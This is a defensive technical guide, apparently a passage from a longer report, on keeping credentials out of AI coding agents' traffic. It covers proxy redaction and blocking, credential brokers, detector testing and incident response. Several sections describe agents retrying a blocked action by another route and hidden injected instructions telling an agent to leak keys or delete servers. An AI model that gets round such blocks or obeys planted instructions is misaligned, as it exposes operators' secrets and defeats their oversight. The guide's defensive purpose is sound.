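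PromptGate's 18 built-in patterns include the AWS key ID but not the matching secret. If the deployment agent's settings file went through PromptGate in redaction mode, PromptGate would remove the ID but let the secret, which is more sensitive, reach the provider. In blocking mode, detecting the ID would be enough to stop both.

False alarms are a reason to prefer redaction to blocking, but redaction can also make a harmless task fail. If each new message in a 40-message task has a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks will have at least one (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). Blocking interrupts all of those tasks, while redaction lets them continue with altered text. LiteLLM's *Secret Detection/Redaction (Enterprise-only)* lists an entropy limit of 3.0 for hexadecimal strings among its default settings. A typical Git commit hash has an entropy of about 3.7, so the filter may replace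 commit hashes, and an agent can't restore an earlier version of a project without its hash. LiteLLM lets operators choose which detectors run, in case developers complain that the filter makes answers worse.

Blocking a message at least produces an error that someone can investigate, whereas wrongly redacting one may cause a failure several steps later with no sign of the reason. An operator who chooses redaction should therefore record each replacement and use a placeholder that makes clear to the model that a filter removed something.

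Redaction is therefore suitable when the recipient should get the rest of the message and the credential is incidental to it. Blocking is better when the message is going to the wrong recipient or contains so many credentials that the detector has probably missed some.

### Requests to the provider

Once the agent has read a file that contains a key, blocking can end the task. The deployment agent's second request contains the settings file. If the proxy refuses it, the harness still has the file in its conversation history, so a retry contains the same key and the proxy refuses that too. To continue, the harness has to remove the tool result from the history or replace its contents.

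The check has to cover the whole request, not just the newest message. *Egress Gates and the Prompt Data Boundary* (2026) explains why rules in the agent's own software aren't enough. The agent may have read a file before the operator added a rule against reading it, in which case the credential is already in the conversation. A key may also be in source code that the agent needs to read.

LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails* describes a `during_call` mode, which sends a request to the model and the checking service at the same time. This saves time, and the harness doesn't get the model's answer until the check has finished, but the provider has already received any key the check finds. To keep a credential from the provider, the operator needs the `pre_call` mode, which checks the request before sending it to the model.

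Reversible placeholders allow the deployment task to continue without giving the provider the key:

1. The harness sends the settings file, and the proxy replaces the key with a placeholder.
2. The model corrects the region and returns an `edit_file` call that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy restores the key, and the harness writes a correct file.
4. The harness resends the conversation, which now contains the key twice, and the proxy replaces both copies with the same placeholder.
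5. The model returns an `add_comment` call that contains the placeholder.

If the proxy also restores the key in step 5, the harness posts the real key on the issue tracker. This is a likely mistake, because restoring everything is the simplest design. Waterwall restores placeholders in the provider's response before the agent receives it. Dendrux, an agent framework that uses placeholders for personal data, restores the original values throughout a tool call's arguments. Software that works this way keeps data from the provider but doesn't stop a tool from sending it elsewhere. The proxy needs to check each call's destination against the list of permitted flows, and restore the key for `edit_file` but not for `add_comment`.

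Restoring the key also depends on the model copying the placeholder exactly. If the model shortens it or changes a character, the proxy can't find the original. The placeholder's appearance has some effect on this. AgentProxy replaces a key with a made-up one that starts with the same characters, so code that checks the format still accepts it. However, a developer who later finds the made-up key in a file can't easily tell it's fake, and a second scanner may flag it.

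An operator that runs a model on its own computers can send requests with sensitive data to that model instead of redacting or blocking them. LiteLLM's list of guardrails includes one that does this. The agent still gets the complete file, and none of the request reaches the outside provider. However, the operator's own model may be less capable, and its answers can still contain the key.

### Tool results

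A filter between the tool and the model can catch a credential before it enters the conversation. With ai-tool-guard, the harness runs such filters after each tool call. A filter can pass the result on, redact parts of it or withhold it completely, and the software records which rules made changes. If the filter redacts or withholds the credential, it never enters the history, so the proxy doesn't have to find it again in every later request.

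The right action depends on what the agent will do with the result. For a log or a web page, irreversible redaction is usually harmless. A file that the agent will edit and save needs reversible placeholders or a tool that changes only single lines. If `edit_file` could replace only the line with the region, it would never write the redacted key back to the file.

Withholding the whole result makes sense when the agent had no reason to fetch it. If the deployment agent opened a file of production database passwords, redacting the passwords would still show it server names and usernames that its task doesn't need.

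### Visible answers and streaming

Whether to restore a redacted secret in a visible answer depends on who will read it. PromptGate's redaction mode restores the secret, which is right for a developer who supplied it. If a support chatbot quotes a database password from an error log to a customer, the proxy should leave the password redacted.

When an answer is streamed, no action can recall text that the reader already has. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock checks each part of the answer before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends the text immediately and checks it in the background. If it finds a credential, it blocks the rest of the answer, but the reader may already have the credential. AWS doesn't support masking in this mode.

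The size of each checked part also matters. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), Bedrock's agents apply the filter every 50 characters by default. If a filter checked each 50-character part separately, a randomly positioned 20-character key ID would be split between parts 38% of the time, and a 40-character AWS secret 78% of the time. Google's Model Armor offers a similar choice between a buffered mode, which processes all the text together, and a real-time mode, which processes each part by itself, according to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*.

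Cloudflare's gateway avoids the problem by collecting the complete answer and scanning it before releasing it, according to *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*. A reader who would have seen the first words after a second may have to wait half a minute for a long answer. This delay may matter little for a coding agent, since the harness can't run a tool call until the call is complete.

### Tool-call arguments

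A tool call's arguments must still be valid after any change. `[REDACTED]` can replace a password in a comment or an email, but in a command it changes what the program does. With its password redacted, the database backup `mysqldump -u shop -pHarbour2024 orders` would try to log in with the wrong password, and several such attempts could lock the account. Blocking the call and returning a clear error is better here, unless a broker can supply the password.

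Some gateways can alter arguments before the tool runs. Bifrost, a gateway for model and MCP traffic, redacts credentials in the arguments of an MCP call before execution and in the text of the result afterwards. An operator could redact credentials in calls to `add_comment` but block calls that contain them when the tool runs commands.

If the destination isn't on the operator's list, the proxy should refuse the whole call even if it could remove the credential, because the rest of the message may be just as sensitive. Human approval is useful when the decision is less certain, such as when the agent sends a credential to a permitted service for the first time. It works best for rare calls, because a person who has to approve every harmless `edit_file` call may soon stop reading them.

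### Masks, error messages and logs

Some masks leave part of the credential visible so that people can tell which one it was. This is riskier for short credentials. Suppose a mask shows the first four and last four characters. An AWS secret still has 32 hidden characters, each with 64 possible values, so nobody can guess it. The password `Harbour2024` becomes `Harb***2024`. If the hidden characters are lower-case letters, there are only 26³, or 17,576, possibilities, and most people could guess the word. It is safer to hide the whole value and show its type instead.

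Hashing a credential has a similar weakness for short passwords if the hash has no secret key. Bifrost's *Secrets Detection* offers replacement (the default), masking and hashing.

An error message that includes a detected credential can leak it again. PromptGate's documentation warns against errors such as "Secret detected: AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE", because the harness may log the error, monitoring systems may copy it, and the agent may save it in its history. If the harness returns the error to the model as a tool result, the next request also sends the key to the provider. PromptGate's own errors include only the type of credential. Cloudflare's *Set up Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* lists error codes for blocked requests and responses, and a header that identifies the matching rules without including the matched text.

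Logs need a separate decision, because a filter may change a message but leave the original in a log. Bedrock's logs of model requests always contain the original input. The filter can also return a trace to the application, which includes the matched value so that the application can use it. An application that saves these traces also saves the secrets that the filter found.

Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Sensitive Information filter enabled* requires operators to block sensitive data instead of masking it, partly to keep it out of logs. Blocking alone can't keep the data out of Bedrock's request logs, since AWS states that they retain the original content whatever action the guardrail takes. AWS recommends a separate masking feature for the logs.

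Conversely, Bifrost's `logs_only` mode removes credentials from its logs but sends the live message unchanged. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* likewise distinguishes between redacting the records that an application exports and checking a request before it reaches the model. Both are useful, but an operator who turns on "redaction" should check which kind it provides.

The code that reports a match should return only a verdict and a credential type. Custom guardrails that returned more led to LiteLLM's March 2026 logging incident.

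### Retries after a refusal

Errico and colleagues warn that agents can keep trying a blocked operation by other paths, although they don't measure how often this happens. If the gateway refuses the deployment agent's comment, the agent might post the same text with `run_command`, which doesn't go through the MCP gateway. The operator therefore needs the same rule on every route the agent can use.

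A helpful error makes this less likely by giving the agent a permitted way to finish its task. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a plug-in that stops an agent from reading secrets directly from AWS's secret store. The refusal includes an instruction to use a reference to the secret, which a separate program resolves. For the deployment agent, the error message could include the reason for the block, that the comment contains an AWS key ID, and an instruction to describe the change without quoting the settings.

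The retries may also come from a hidden instruction, and a helpful error message won't stop those. The operator can count refusals and pause the session after two or three. A single refusal may result from a careless comment, but a person should review the session if the agent tries to send the same credential by a second route.

### Four products on the deployment task

The documentation of four widely used products shows how much the available actions vary.

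| Product | Actions on a match | Tool calls and results | Streamed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Detect only, mask or block | Doesn't check them | Holds text by default; the asynchronous mode sends it first |
| Google Model Armor | Log only or block; the advanced configuration can also redact | Checks the text that the application submits | Buffered, or part by part |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Flag or block | Checks them if they are in the message body | Holds the complete answer |
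| LiteLLM's `hide-secrets` filter | Redact | Redacts both; the operator can exempt most results | Not applicable, because it runs on requests |

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has separate categories for AWS key IDs, AWS secrets and passwords. It also lets the operator choose different actions for prompts and responses, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. But the filter doesn't check tool-call arguments, tool results or tool definitions. In the deployment task, every copy of the key in the provider stream is in a tool call or a tool result, so the filter wouldn't check any of them.

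According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor returns a verdict and the calling service is responsible for blocking the message. If Bifrost is the calling service, it substitutes Model Armor's redacted text when there is any and otherwise intervenes. Model Armor's basic configuration searches for Google Cloud credentials but doesn't list AWS keys, so the deployment task would need the advanced configuration. Neither Model Armor nor Cloudflare decodes Base64. Google advises applications to submit only the user's latest message as the prompt. A harness that followed this advice would have to submit tool results separately, or the settings file would go unchecked.

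Cloudflare's gateway would scan the settings file inside the request. If a rule matched the key, the gateway could either record the key and send it to the provider, or block the request and stop the task. The gateway may also cache a flagged answer and reuse it without another scan. If the operator then changes the rule from flagging to blocking, the old answer remains available until the cache entry expires.

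LiteLLM's filter would remove the key from the tool result and let the task continue. The model would then probably write `[REDACTED]` into the settings file. The operator can prevent this by exempting tool results from the filter, but that would send the key to the provider.

None of these standard settings both completes the repair and keeps the key from the provider. The products' documentation describes their intended behavior but not their accuracy, so an operator also needs to test them on real traffic.

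### Withholding the credential

If the agent never has the real key, the detector doesn't have to find it in every message. The simplest way to withhold a credential is not to give it to the agent at all. *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth* (2026) describes a setting in OpenAI's Codex that controls which environment variables the agent's commands inherit. Its `core` option passes on only basic ones, such as the user's home folder. A setting like this could have limited the leak of environment variables in NordLayer's GitLab incident. It doesn't protect credentials in files, and a command that needs one of the missing variables will fail.

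A credential broker withholds the credential but keeps the access. It works like this for an ordinary access token:

1. The operator stores the real token in the broker and lists the servers that may receive it.
2. The agent's environment contains a placeholder, such as `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}`.
3. A tool sends a request with the placeholder in the header that authorises it.
4. The broker checks the destination. If the server is on the list, the broker inserts the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses the request or leaves the placeholder in it.
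5. The broker removes any copy of the token from the server's response before the agent receives it.

sproxy, a small open-source broker, uses placeholders of this form, inserts the real secrets only for approved servers and keeps a record of requests. It also scans outgoing traffic for leaks.

AWS keys need an extra step because the secret is used to sign requests and is never sent to AWS. The deployment script would sign the request with the placeholder, and AWS would reject the signature. The broker therefore has to replace that signature with one made using the real secret. Connections that don't use web protocols, such as those to many databases, need a broker that understands their protocol.

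AWS's coding-agent plug-in instead uses a program called `asm-exec`, which replaces a reference with the real secret when it starts a command. This also works for commands that connect to a database. According to AWS, the secret exists only in that program's memory and in the arguments of the command it starts. This keeps the secret out of the conversation but doesn't fully protect it from an agent with a shell, because on many systems other programs run by the same user can read a command's arguments.

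With a broker, the deployment task needs no redaction. The settings file contains placeholders, so the provider receives placeholders, `edit_file` writes them back correctly, and a comment that quotes them gives nobody access. An upload to an attacker's server delivers a useless string. This protection works whether or not a scanner recognises the credential's format.

A broker can still put the real credential in the wrong part of a request. A GitHub token's list of allowed destinations has to include GitHub, so if the broker replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared, an agent that quoted `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}` in a public GitHub comment would publish the real token. The broker should therefore insert the token only in the header or field where the service expects it.

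The larger limit is that an agent can misuse access without seeing the credential. A hidden instruction could tell the deployment agent to delete the company's servers. The request would go to AWS, an approved destination, and the broker would sign it. An agent with a brokered GitHub token could copy private code into a public repository in the same way. To limit the damage, the operator can give the underlying credential narrow permissions, restrict the types of request the broker accepts, and require approval before the agent deletes or publishes anything.

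Brokers also protect only the credentials that the operator has moved into them. A password that someone pasted into a Confluence page will still reach the agent as plain text. Because the broker holds many working credentials, it needs the same protection as any other gateway that stores keys.

### Decision table

| Situation | Action | What the operator still has to manage |
|---|---|---|
| A tool needs a credential to authenticate | Credential broker | Misuse of the access, and security of the broker |
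| The operator doesn't yet know how accurate a new rule is | Log only, for a limited trial | Every real leak during the trial, including replacement of the exposed credentials |
| A log or web page contains a credential that the task doesn't need | Irreversible redaction before the model reads it | Credentials that the scanner misses, and text that it removes by mistake |
| The agent has to edit and save a file that contains a credential | Reversible placeholder, restored only in that file | The store of originals, and placeholders that the model changes |
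| The agent opens a file of credentials unrelated to its task | Withhold the whole result and return an error | Other ways for the agent to read the file |
| A request to the provider contains several credentials or a private key | Block it, and remove the source from the conversation history | An interrupted task |
| A visible answer contains a credential that its reader may not see | Irreversible redaction, with the text held until the scan is complete | Slower answers |
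| A comment or email to a permitted service contains a credential | Irreversible redaction, or blocking with an error that asks for a clean version | Retries by another route |
| A command contains a password | Broker if possible, otherwise block | Commands that the broker can't handle |
| A tool call sends a credential to an unlisted destination | Block, and pause the session if the agent tries again | The hidden instruction or faulty configuration that caused the call |
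| A rare but plausible call sends a credential to a permitted service for the first time | Human approval, with refusal if nobody answers | Delay, and mistaken approvals |

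## Testing the detector and responding to an alert

An operator who has chosen an action for each situation still doesn't know how often the detector will trigger it by mistake, or fail to trigger it at all. To find out, the operator has to test the detector on its own agents' traffic:

1. Write down which traffic the detector covers.
2. Send dummy credentials of every format through every covered path.
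3. Replay ordinary agent work and count the false alarms.
4. Measure the delay.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the tools, the model or the detector.

### The list of covered traffic

For each path that data can take out of the agent's environment, the list should show whether the detector reads it, the network blocks it, or neither. The 15 action paths from guardscope are a good starting point. Without a list, an operator can wrongly take a lack of alerts to mean that no data is leaking. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that inspects the tool lists of MCP servers. The comparison had to leave out 2,068 agent sessions that used only built-in tools, because they had no MCP server for the scanner to inspect, so it could not have raised an alarm on them.

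The list should also separate traffic the detector can read from traffic that passes through unread. In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a network data loss prevention system detected two of four scripted attacks on a computing cluster. The system monitored outgoing connections but could not read encrypted traffic to permitted services. Four attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, but an operator should expect the same limitation wherever the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic.

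### Dummy credentials on every path

The operator can arrange the test as a grid of credential formats and covered paths. If the deployment agent handles seven formats and has six covered paths, including tool results, visible answers, MCP calls and pushes to a code host, the grid has 42 cells. Each cell needs a message with its own dummy credential.

A dummy credential must have the right prefix, length, checksum and internal structure, or a good scanner will ignore it, as it may ignore AWS's documented example key. To test fingerprints, the operator must first add the dummy to the central credential store.

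The test keys should vary more in context than in value. Mishra's comparison showed that testing 100 keys in identical quoted assignments reveals little more than testing one. It's more useful to put keys of the same format in a command, a web address, a JSON string and a streamed answer.

Each dummy should go to a server that the operator controls, so that the operator can check the server's log to see whether it arrived. If the detector raised no alarm and the dummy didn't arrive, something else stopped the message, and the result in that cell can't be used to judge the detector. The next table lists other results and their likely causes.

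| Failed test | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every format goes undetected on one path | The traffic bypasses the proxy, or the proxy can't decrypt it |
| One format goes undetected on every path | The rule is missing or faulty, or the dummy has the wrong structure |
| The detector finds a key in plain text but not in a tool call | The proxy doesn't parse or decode the arguments fully |
| The detector finds a key in a complete answer but not in a streamed one | The overlap buffer is missing or too short |
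| The detector raises an alarm, but the dummy still arrives | The rule only logs, or the scan finishes after the proxy has forwarded the text |
| The dummy appears in the detector's own logs | An error message, trace or debugging setting copies the matched text |
| Messages get through unscanned when the operator stops the detector | The proxy fails open, meaning that it forwards traffic it can't check |

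*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a tool-call checker with 13 automated tests that confirm it stays safe when one of its components breaks. An operator can run similar tests by stopping the scanner, pushing it to its memory limit or cutting its connection to a second checker.

Some test samples should stay hidden from whoever writes the rules, because people can fit rules to the samples they have seen. Chauhan and Revankar kept a whole set of encoded and divided credentials out of their activation probe's training data. AgentTrust's verdicts were correct in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that its developers had written, and in 97.0% after they loaded four optional rules for compatibility with the benchmark, so the higher figure partly measures how well the rules fit the test.

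### Replaying ordinary work

The operator counts false alarms by running recorded sessions through the detector without executing the tool calls again. A person then examines each alarm, since a recording of ordinary work may contain real leaks. The recordings also contain real credentials, so they need the same protection as the credentials.

The recordings should have the same mix of actions as the agent's daily work. *Aegis OS* (2026), which is unrelated to the Aegis argument checker, analysed 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. Shell commands made up 11,070 of these calls, and 39% of the commands chained several programs or contained a short script. A test made up of database queries and file reads would miss most of the text that confuses a detector in such sessions.

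The size of the collection limits how low a false-alarm rate the operator can claim. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 28,087 calls, that is up to about 107 false alarms per million. Calls from the same session resemble one another, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

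If the operator replays tasks with a live model instead of a recording, some will fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. *AgentGuardian* (2026) counts harmless tasks that the control wrongly refused separately from those that failed because the model called the wrong tool. Without this distinction, a weak model makes the detector look worse than it is.

### Delay, and when to repeat the test

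The operator should record the median delay and the delay for the slowest 1% of messages, with and without the detector, because the average doesn't show the long delays that annoy users. The test should include the longest conversations, because the proxy may scan the whole history each time. It should also include streamed answers, where the wait for the first words matters most.

A second check can add more delay than the first, even if it runs on only a few calls. The sessions in *Aegis OS* averaged about 540 tool calls. A rule-based check that took 8 milliseconds per call would add about 4 seconds to a session. If 1.2% of the calls then went to a language model that took 2 seconds to answer, the second check would add another 13 seconds.

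A new tool can open a path that the grid doesn't include, and a new protocol version can move data to a field that the proxy doesn't scan. Corrections to the detector also need a full test, as Mishra's first repair showed. Between changes, the operator can send one dummy a day through each path to check that the proxy still works.

A change of model matters because models differ in what they leak and under which instructions. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents would enter credentials on suspicious login pages. When the user told the agent to sign in, GPT-5-mini leaked in 71.9% of cases. The rate fell to 22.4% when the instructions gave the official domain and told the agent to compare it with the page's address. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4% of cases with a misspelt domain, but in 90.6% of cases where the domain was correct and the connection was unencrypted. Switching models could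 therefore change both the number and the kind of leaks, even if the detector stays the same. The results also suggest testing whether the detector raises an alarm when a dummy credential goes to a permitted server over an unencrypted connection.

### Results from source code and web pages

Most published scanner tests use source code or web pages, where credentials tend to appear in settings and assignments. Microsoft says pattern matching works reasonably well on code, but credentials in emails, chat messages and documents may be split up, reformatted or partly redacted. Agent traffic mixes all of these kinds of text. A harmless string can also cause a false alarm in every later request, because the harness resends it.

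Classifiers have a similar problem with unfamiliar text. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for agents on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files, sending emails and installing packages. With a prompt injection classifier applied to all of them, the system blocked 18 (36%). The classifier caused 14 of these errors and reported complete confidence each time, because its training data contained injected text, not agents' actions. In the default configuration, which sent the troublesome types of action to another check, the system blocked none. By the same 3/*n* rule, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

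A detector's precision on a benchmark is even less likely to carry over to ordinary traffic, because it depends on how common leaks are in the test. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. On 1,000 leaks and 1,000 harmless messages, it raises 800 correct alarms and 12 false ones, for a precision of 98.5%. In ordinary traffic, where leaks are rare, most of its alarms would be false.

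### A million tool calls

In an illustrative example, an operator's agents make a million tool calls, 100 of which contain a leaked credential. The detector again has a recall of 80%, and its false-positive rate is 1.2%, the rate Yuan and colleagues measured for Aegis.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Missed leaks: 100 − 80 = 20
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.012 ≈ 12,000
- Precision: 80 / (80 + 12,000) ≈ 0.66%

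Only about one alarm in 150 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 1,000 hours. The 1.2% false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from six false alarms in 500 calls. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.55% to 2.6%, or between 5,500 and 26,000 false alarms.

The next table shows what would improve the result.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
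|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1.2% | 80 | 12,000 | 0.66% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| False-positive rate of 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 1.2%, then a second check that clears 31.5% of false alarms | 80 | 8,200 | 0.96% |
| 1.2%, then a second check that clears 99% of false alarms and 5% of true ones | 76 | 120 | 39% |

The 31.5% comes from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), in which a second checker, called a guardian, reviewed only the calls that the first check had flagged and cleared 23 of the 73 harmless ones. In another configuration, it cleared 9 of 41 flagged harmless calls and none of 242 flagged harmful ones, so the review seems to let few real attacks through. But even when each clearance also authorised the related later steps, the system blocked 26.3% of harmless tasks,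 down from 32.9%. The study's tasks and attacks were not credential leaks, so the rate is in the table only to illustrate its effect.

A second check of that quality barely changes the precision. For half the remaining alarms to be real, a second check would have to dismiss more than 99% of the false ones. Comparing the destination with the list of permitted flows might come close in some environments, because most harmless calls go to expected places. No second check can recover the 20 leaks that the first check missed.

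Automatic blocking at a 1.2% false-positive rate would stop about 150 harmless calls for every leak. A session of 540 calls would be interrupted six or seven times on average, and hardly any would finish without an interruption. Controls that judge whole tasks have the same problem. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a system called Agent-Sentry lets 95.1% of harmless executions through. At that rate, an operator running 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have to sort out 49 that were wrongly stopped.

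The operator should calculate precision for each rule, because some rules may be precise enough for blocking even when the total precision is too low. Suppose that exact fingerprints of the organisation's own secrets account for 50 of the 80 true alarms and only 10 of the false ones. Their precision is 83%, so the operator can block on those matches and send keyword and entropy matches to a second check. The operator should also combine repeated alarms about the same credential and destination so that one mistake counts once.

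### Five minutes and three weeks

Once an alert is confirmed, the time available to respond depends on who has the credential. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets. In one case, relayed in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), an agent went from searching GitHub to taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud service for storing secrets, in five minutes.

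Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was one observed case, not an average. The five minutes also began with the search, and the secret may already have been public for much longer. Still, the case shows that a team that waits for a weekly maintenance window, or even a meeting, can be too late once an attacker has started looking. The thieves who took hrbrmstr's canary keys tried them within ten seconds.

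A theft can also continue for weeks if nobody notices it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that attackers stole one of its model-provider keys in March 2026 and used it over three weeks. They consumed credits worth about $600,000, an average of nearly $29,000 a day, although the provider had given METR the credits for free.

METR's staff missed the extra usage partly because their own evaluations consume large amounts of model output and often produce strange errors. Some users of their dashboard couldn't see the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding its rate limits. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so it received no bill that could have alerted staff to the theft. The key also had no spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

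An operator needs fast revocation for thefts like the one Microsoft observed, and usage monitoring for thefts like the one METR suffered. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports advice from the US standards institute NIST to give agents credentials that work only for the intended recipient and only as long as necessary. A token that expired after an hour would have ended METR's loss on the first day, unless the thief could obtain new ones, but it would not have prevented a five-minute theft.

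### Preserving evidence without the secret

Investigators need to know what happened, but a log that contains the leaked credential exposes it again. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counts accidentally logging an API key as credential leakage by a developer. More detailed logs carry more risk. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes how Aegis records each call's full arguments and output, which makes an incident easy to reconstruct but also copies any password they contain into the log.

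A record can identify a leak without including the secret. For the deployment agent's comment, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T14:16:09Z",
  "session": "deploy-0412",
  "tool_call": "toolu_07",
  "tool": "add_comment",
  "destination": "tracker.example.com",
  "location": "arguments.text",
  "credential_type": "aws_access_key_id",
  "fingerprint": "5e1c90b7a42d8f36",
  "rule": "aws-key-id-v3",
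  "action": "blocked"
}
```

The fingerprint is a keyed hash of the credential, so an investigator can find every other recorded match for the same AWS key without searching for the key itself. This works only if the hash key stays the same.

Investigators sometimes need the original conversation, for example to find a hidden instruction. The operator can store a redacted copy, or an encrypted one that few people can open and that software deletes after a fixed period. METR made images, or complete copies, of the affected cloud machine and the researcher's laptop. An image preserves evidence that is missing from logs, but also every credential on the disk, so replacing those credentials makes the image safer to keep.

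Saving this evidence must not hold up the response. Software can write the log record in the same moment that it raises the alarm.

### Establishing whether it left, and to whom

The action in the log describes only one message, so the investigator has to find the first message that contained the credential and then every later recipient. If the detector caught only the comment, its log has no fingerprint for the earlier requests, but the investigator can use the tool-call history to find when the agent read `config/deploy.env` and therefore which request first sent the file to the model provider.

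The investigator checks whether each message reached its recipient. A normal reply from the issue tracker confirms delivery. If the tracker has published the comment, it may also have emailed a copy to everyone who follows the issue, and deleting the comment doesn't remove those copies. Part of a streamed answer may have reached the reader before the filter stopped it.

### Revocation and rotation

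Revoking a credential makes it stop working. Rotating it means creating a replacement, moving the programs that use it to the new one and revoking the old one. Deleting the exposed text does not stop the credential from working. Infobae reports that GitHub tells users in its documentation to rotate an exposed credential immediately, and that removing it from a project's history is only part of the clean-up.

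Many organisations never finish this step. GitGuardian states that 64% of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022 were still unrevoked in January 2026. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub apps that still worked, some with administrator access.

A credential may still need rotation after the gateway redacts or blocks a copy of it. Suppose the gateway blocks the deployment agent's comment and the log shows a success. The provider has already received the settings file, including the secret half of the AWS key, in three requests. If the operator's list doesn't permit the provider to have the key, the key had already leaked when the alarm was raised.

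| What the investigation finds | Rotate? |
|---|---|
| The proxy blocked the first message that contained the credential, and no other route was open | Not because of this alert |
| The proxy blocked or redacted a comment, but an unlisted provider had already received the credential | Yes |
| The proxy blocked a comment, and only a permitted provider had received the credential | Not necessarily; it depends on how far the operator trusts the provider's storage |
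| An unlisted server or a public page received the credential | Yes, immediately |
| Nobody can establish where the credential went | Yes |

Revoking a key can also stop the programs that depend on it. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, advises teams to find out which applications use a credential before rotating it. The best time to do this is before any incident, by recording each credential's owner and the programs that use it. If the key is already public and gives access to a production system, a short outage is usually less harmful than leaving the key active, so the operator should revoke it first and repair the affected programs afterwards.

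Software can revoke a key automatically, but a false alarm would then cause an outage. Automatic revocation makes sense only for rules with high precision, such as an exact fingerprint match in a message that reached an unlisted server.

Afterwards, someone should confirm that the old credential no longer works and that every program that needs the new one has it. When the software company Braintrust warned customers that an incident might have exposed their AI provider keys, it told them to revoke the old keys, set up new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change, according to SecurityWeek.

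### Searching for use, and finding the cause

The issuer's logs show whether anyone used the credential. The search should start from the first message that contained it, not the alarm, because the leak may have lasted weeks, as in the NordLayer incident. GitGuardian's article recommends looking for new keys, accounts and role assignments, which can give a thief access after the original key stops working. For model-provider keys, unusual spending can also indicate misuse. Three other Braintrust customers reported suspicious spikes in usage.

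An unfamiliar network address is useful evidence of misuse, but an attacker's requests can also come from a familiar one. Biometric Update describes an attacker who worked from inside a victim's cloud environment, so the requests came from the victim's own addresses. Logs may also be incomplete or cover too short a period, so an operator who finds no misuse should still rotate an exposed key.

The last step is to find what prompted the leak. The investigator traces the session back from the flagged call to the point where the credential entered the conversation, and looks at the developer's task, the project's instruction files and any outside content the agent had read. If a project file contained an instruction to read all the settings, the operator can correct the instruction and move the credential to a broker. If the instruction was hidden in a web page, the investigator also has to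 search other agents' sessions for that page.

METR traced the theft to one researcher's personal cloud machine. It then clarified its rules on putting the organisation's credentials on outside devices and introduced a security review for applications that researchers make public. After a leak through an agent's traffic, the operator can also replace the real key in the flagged message with a dummy, add the message to the test collection, and run that test after every later change to the detector.
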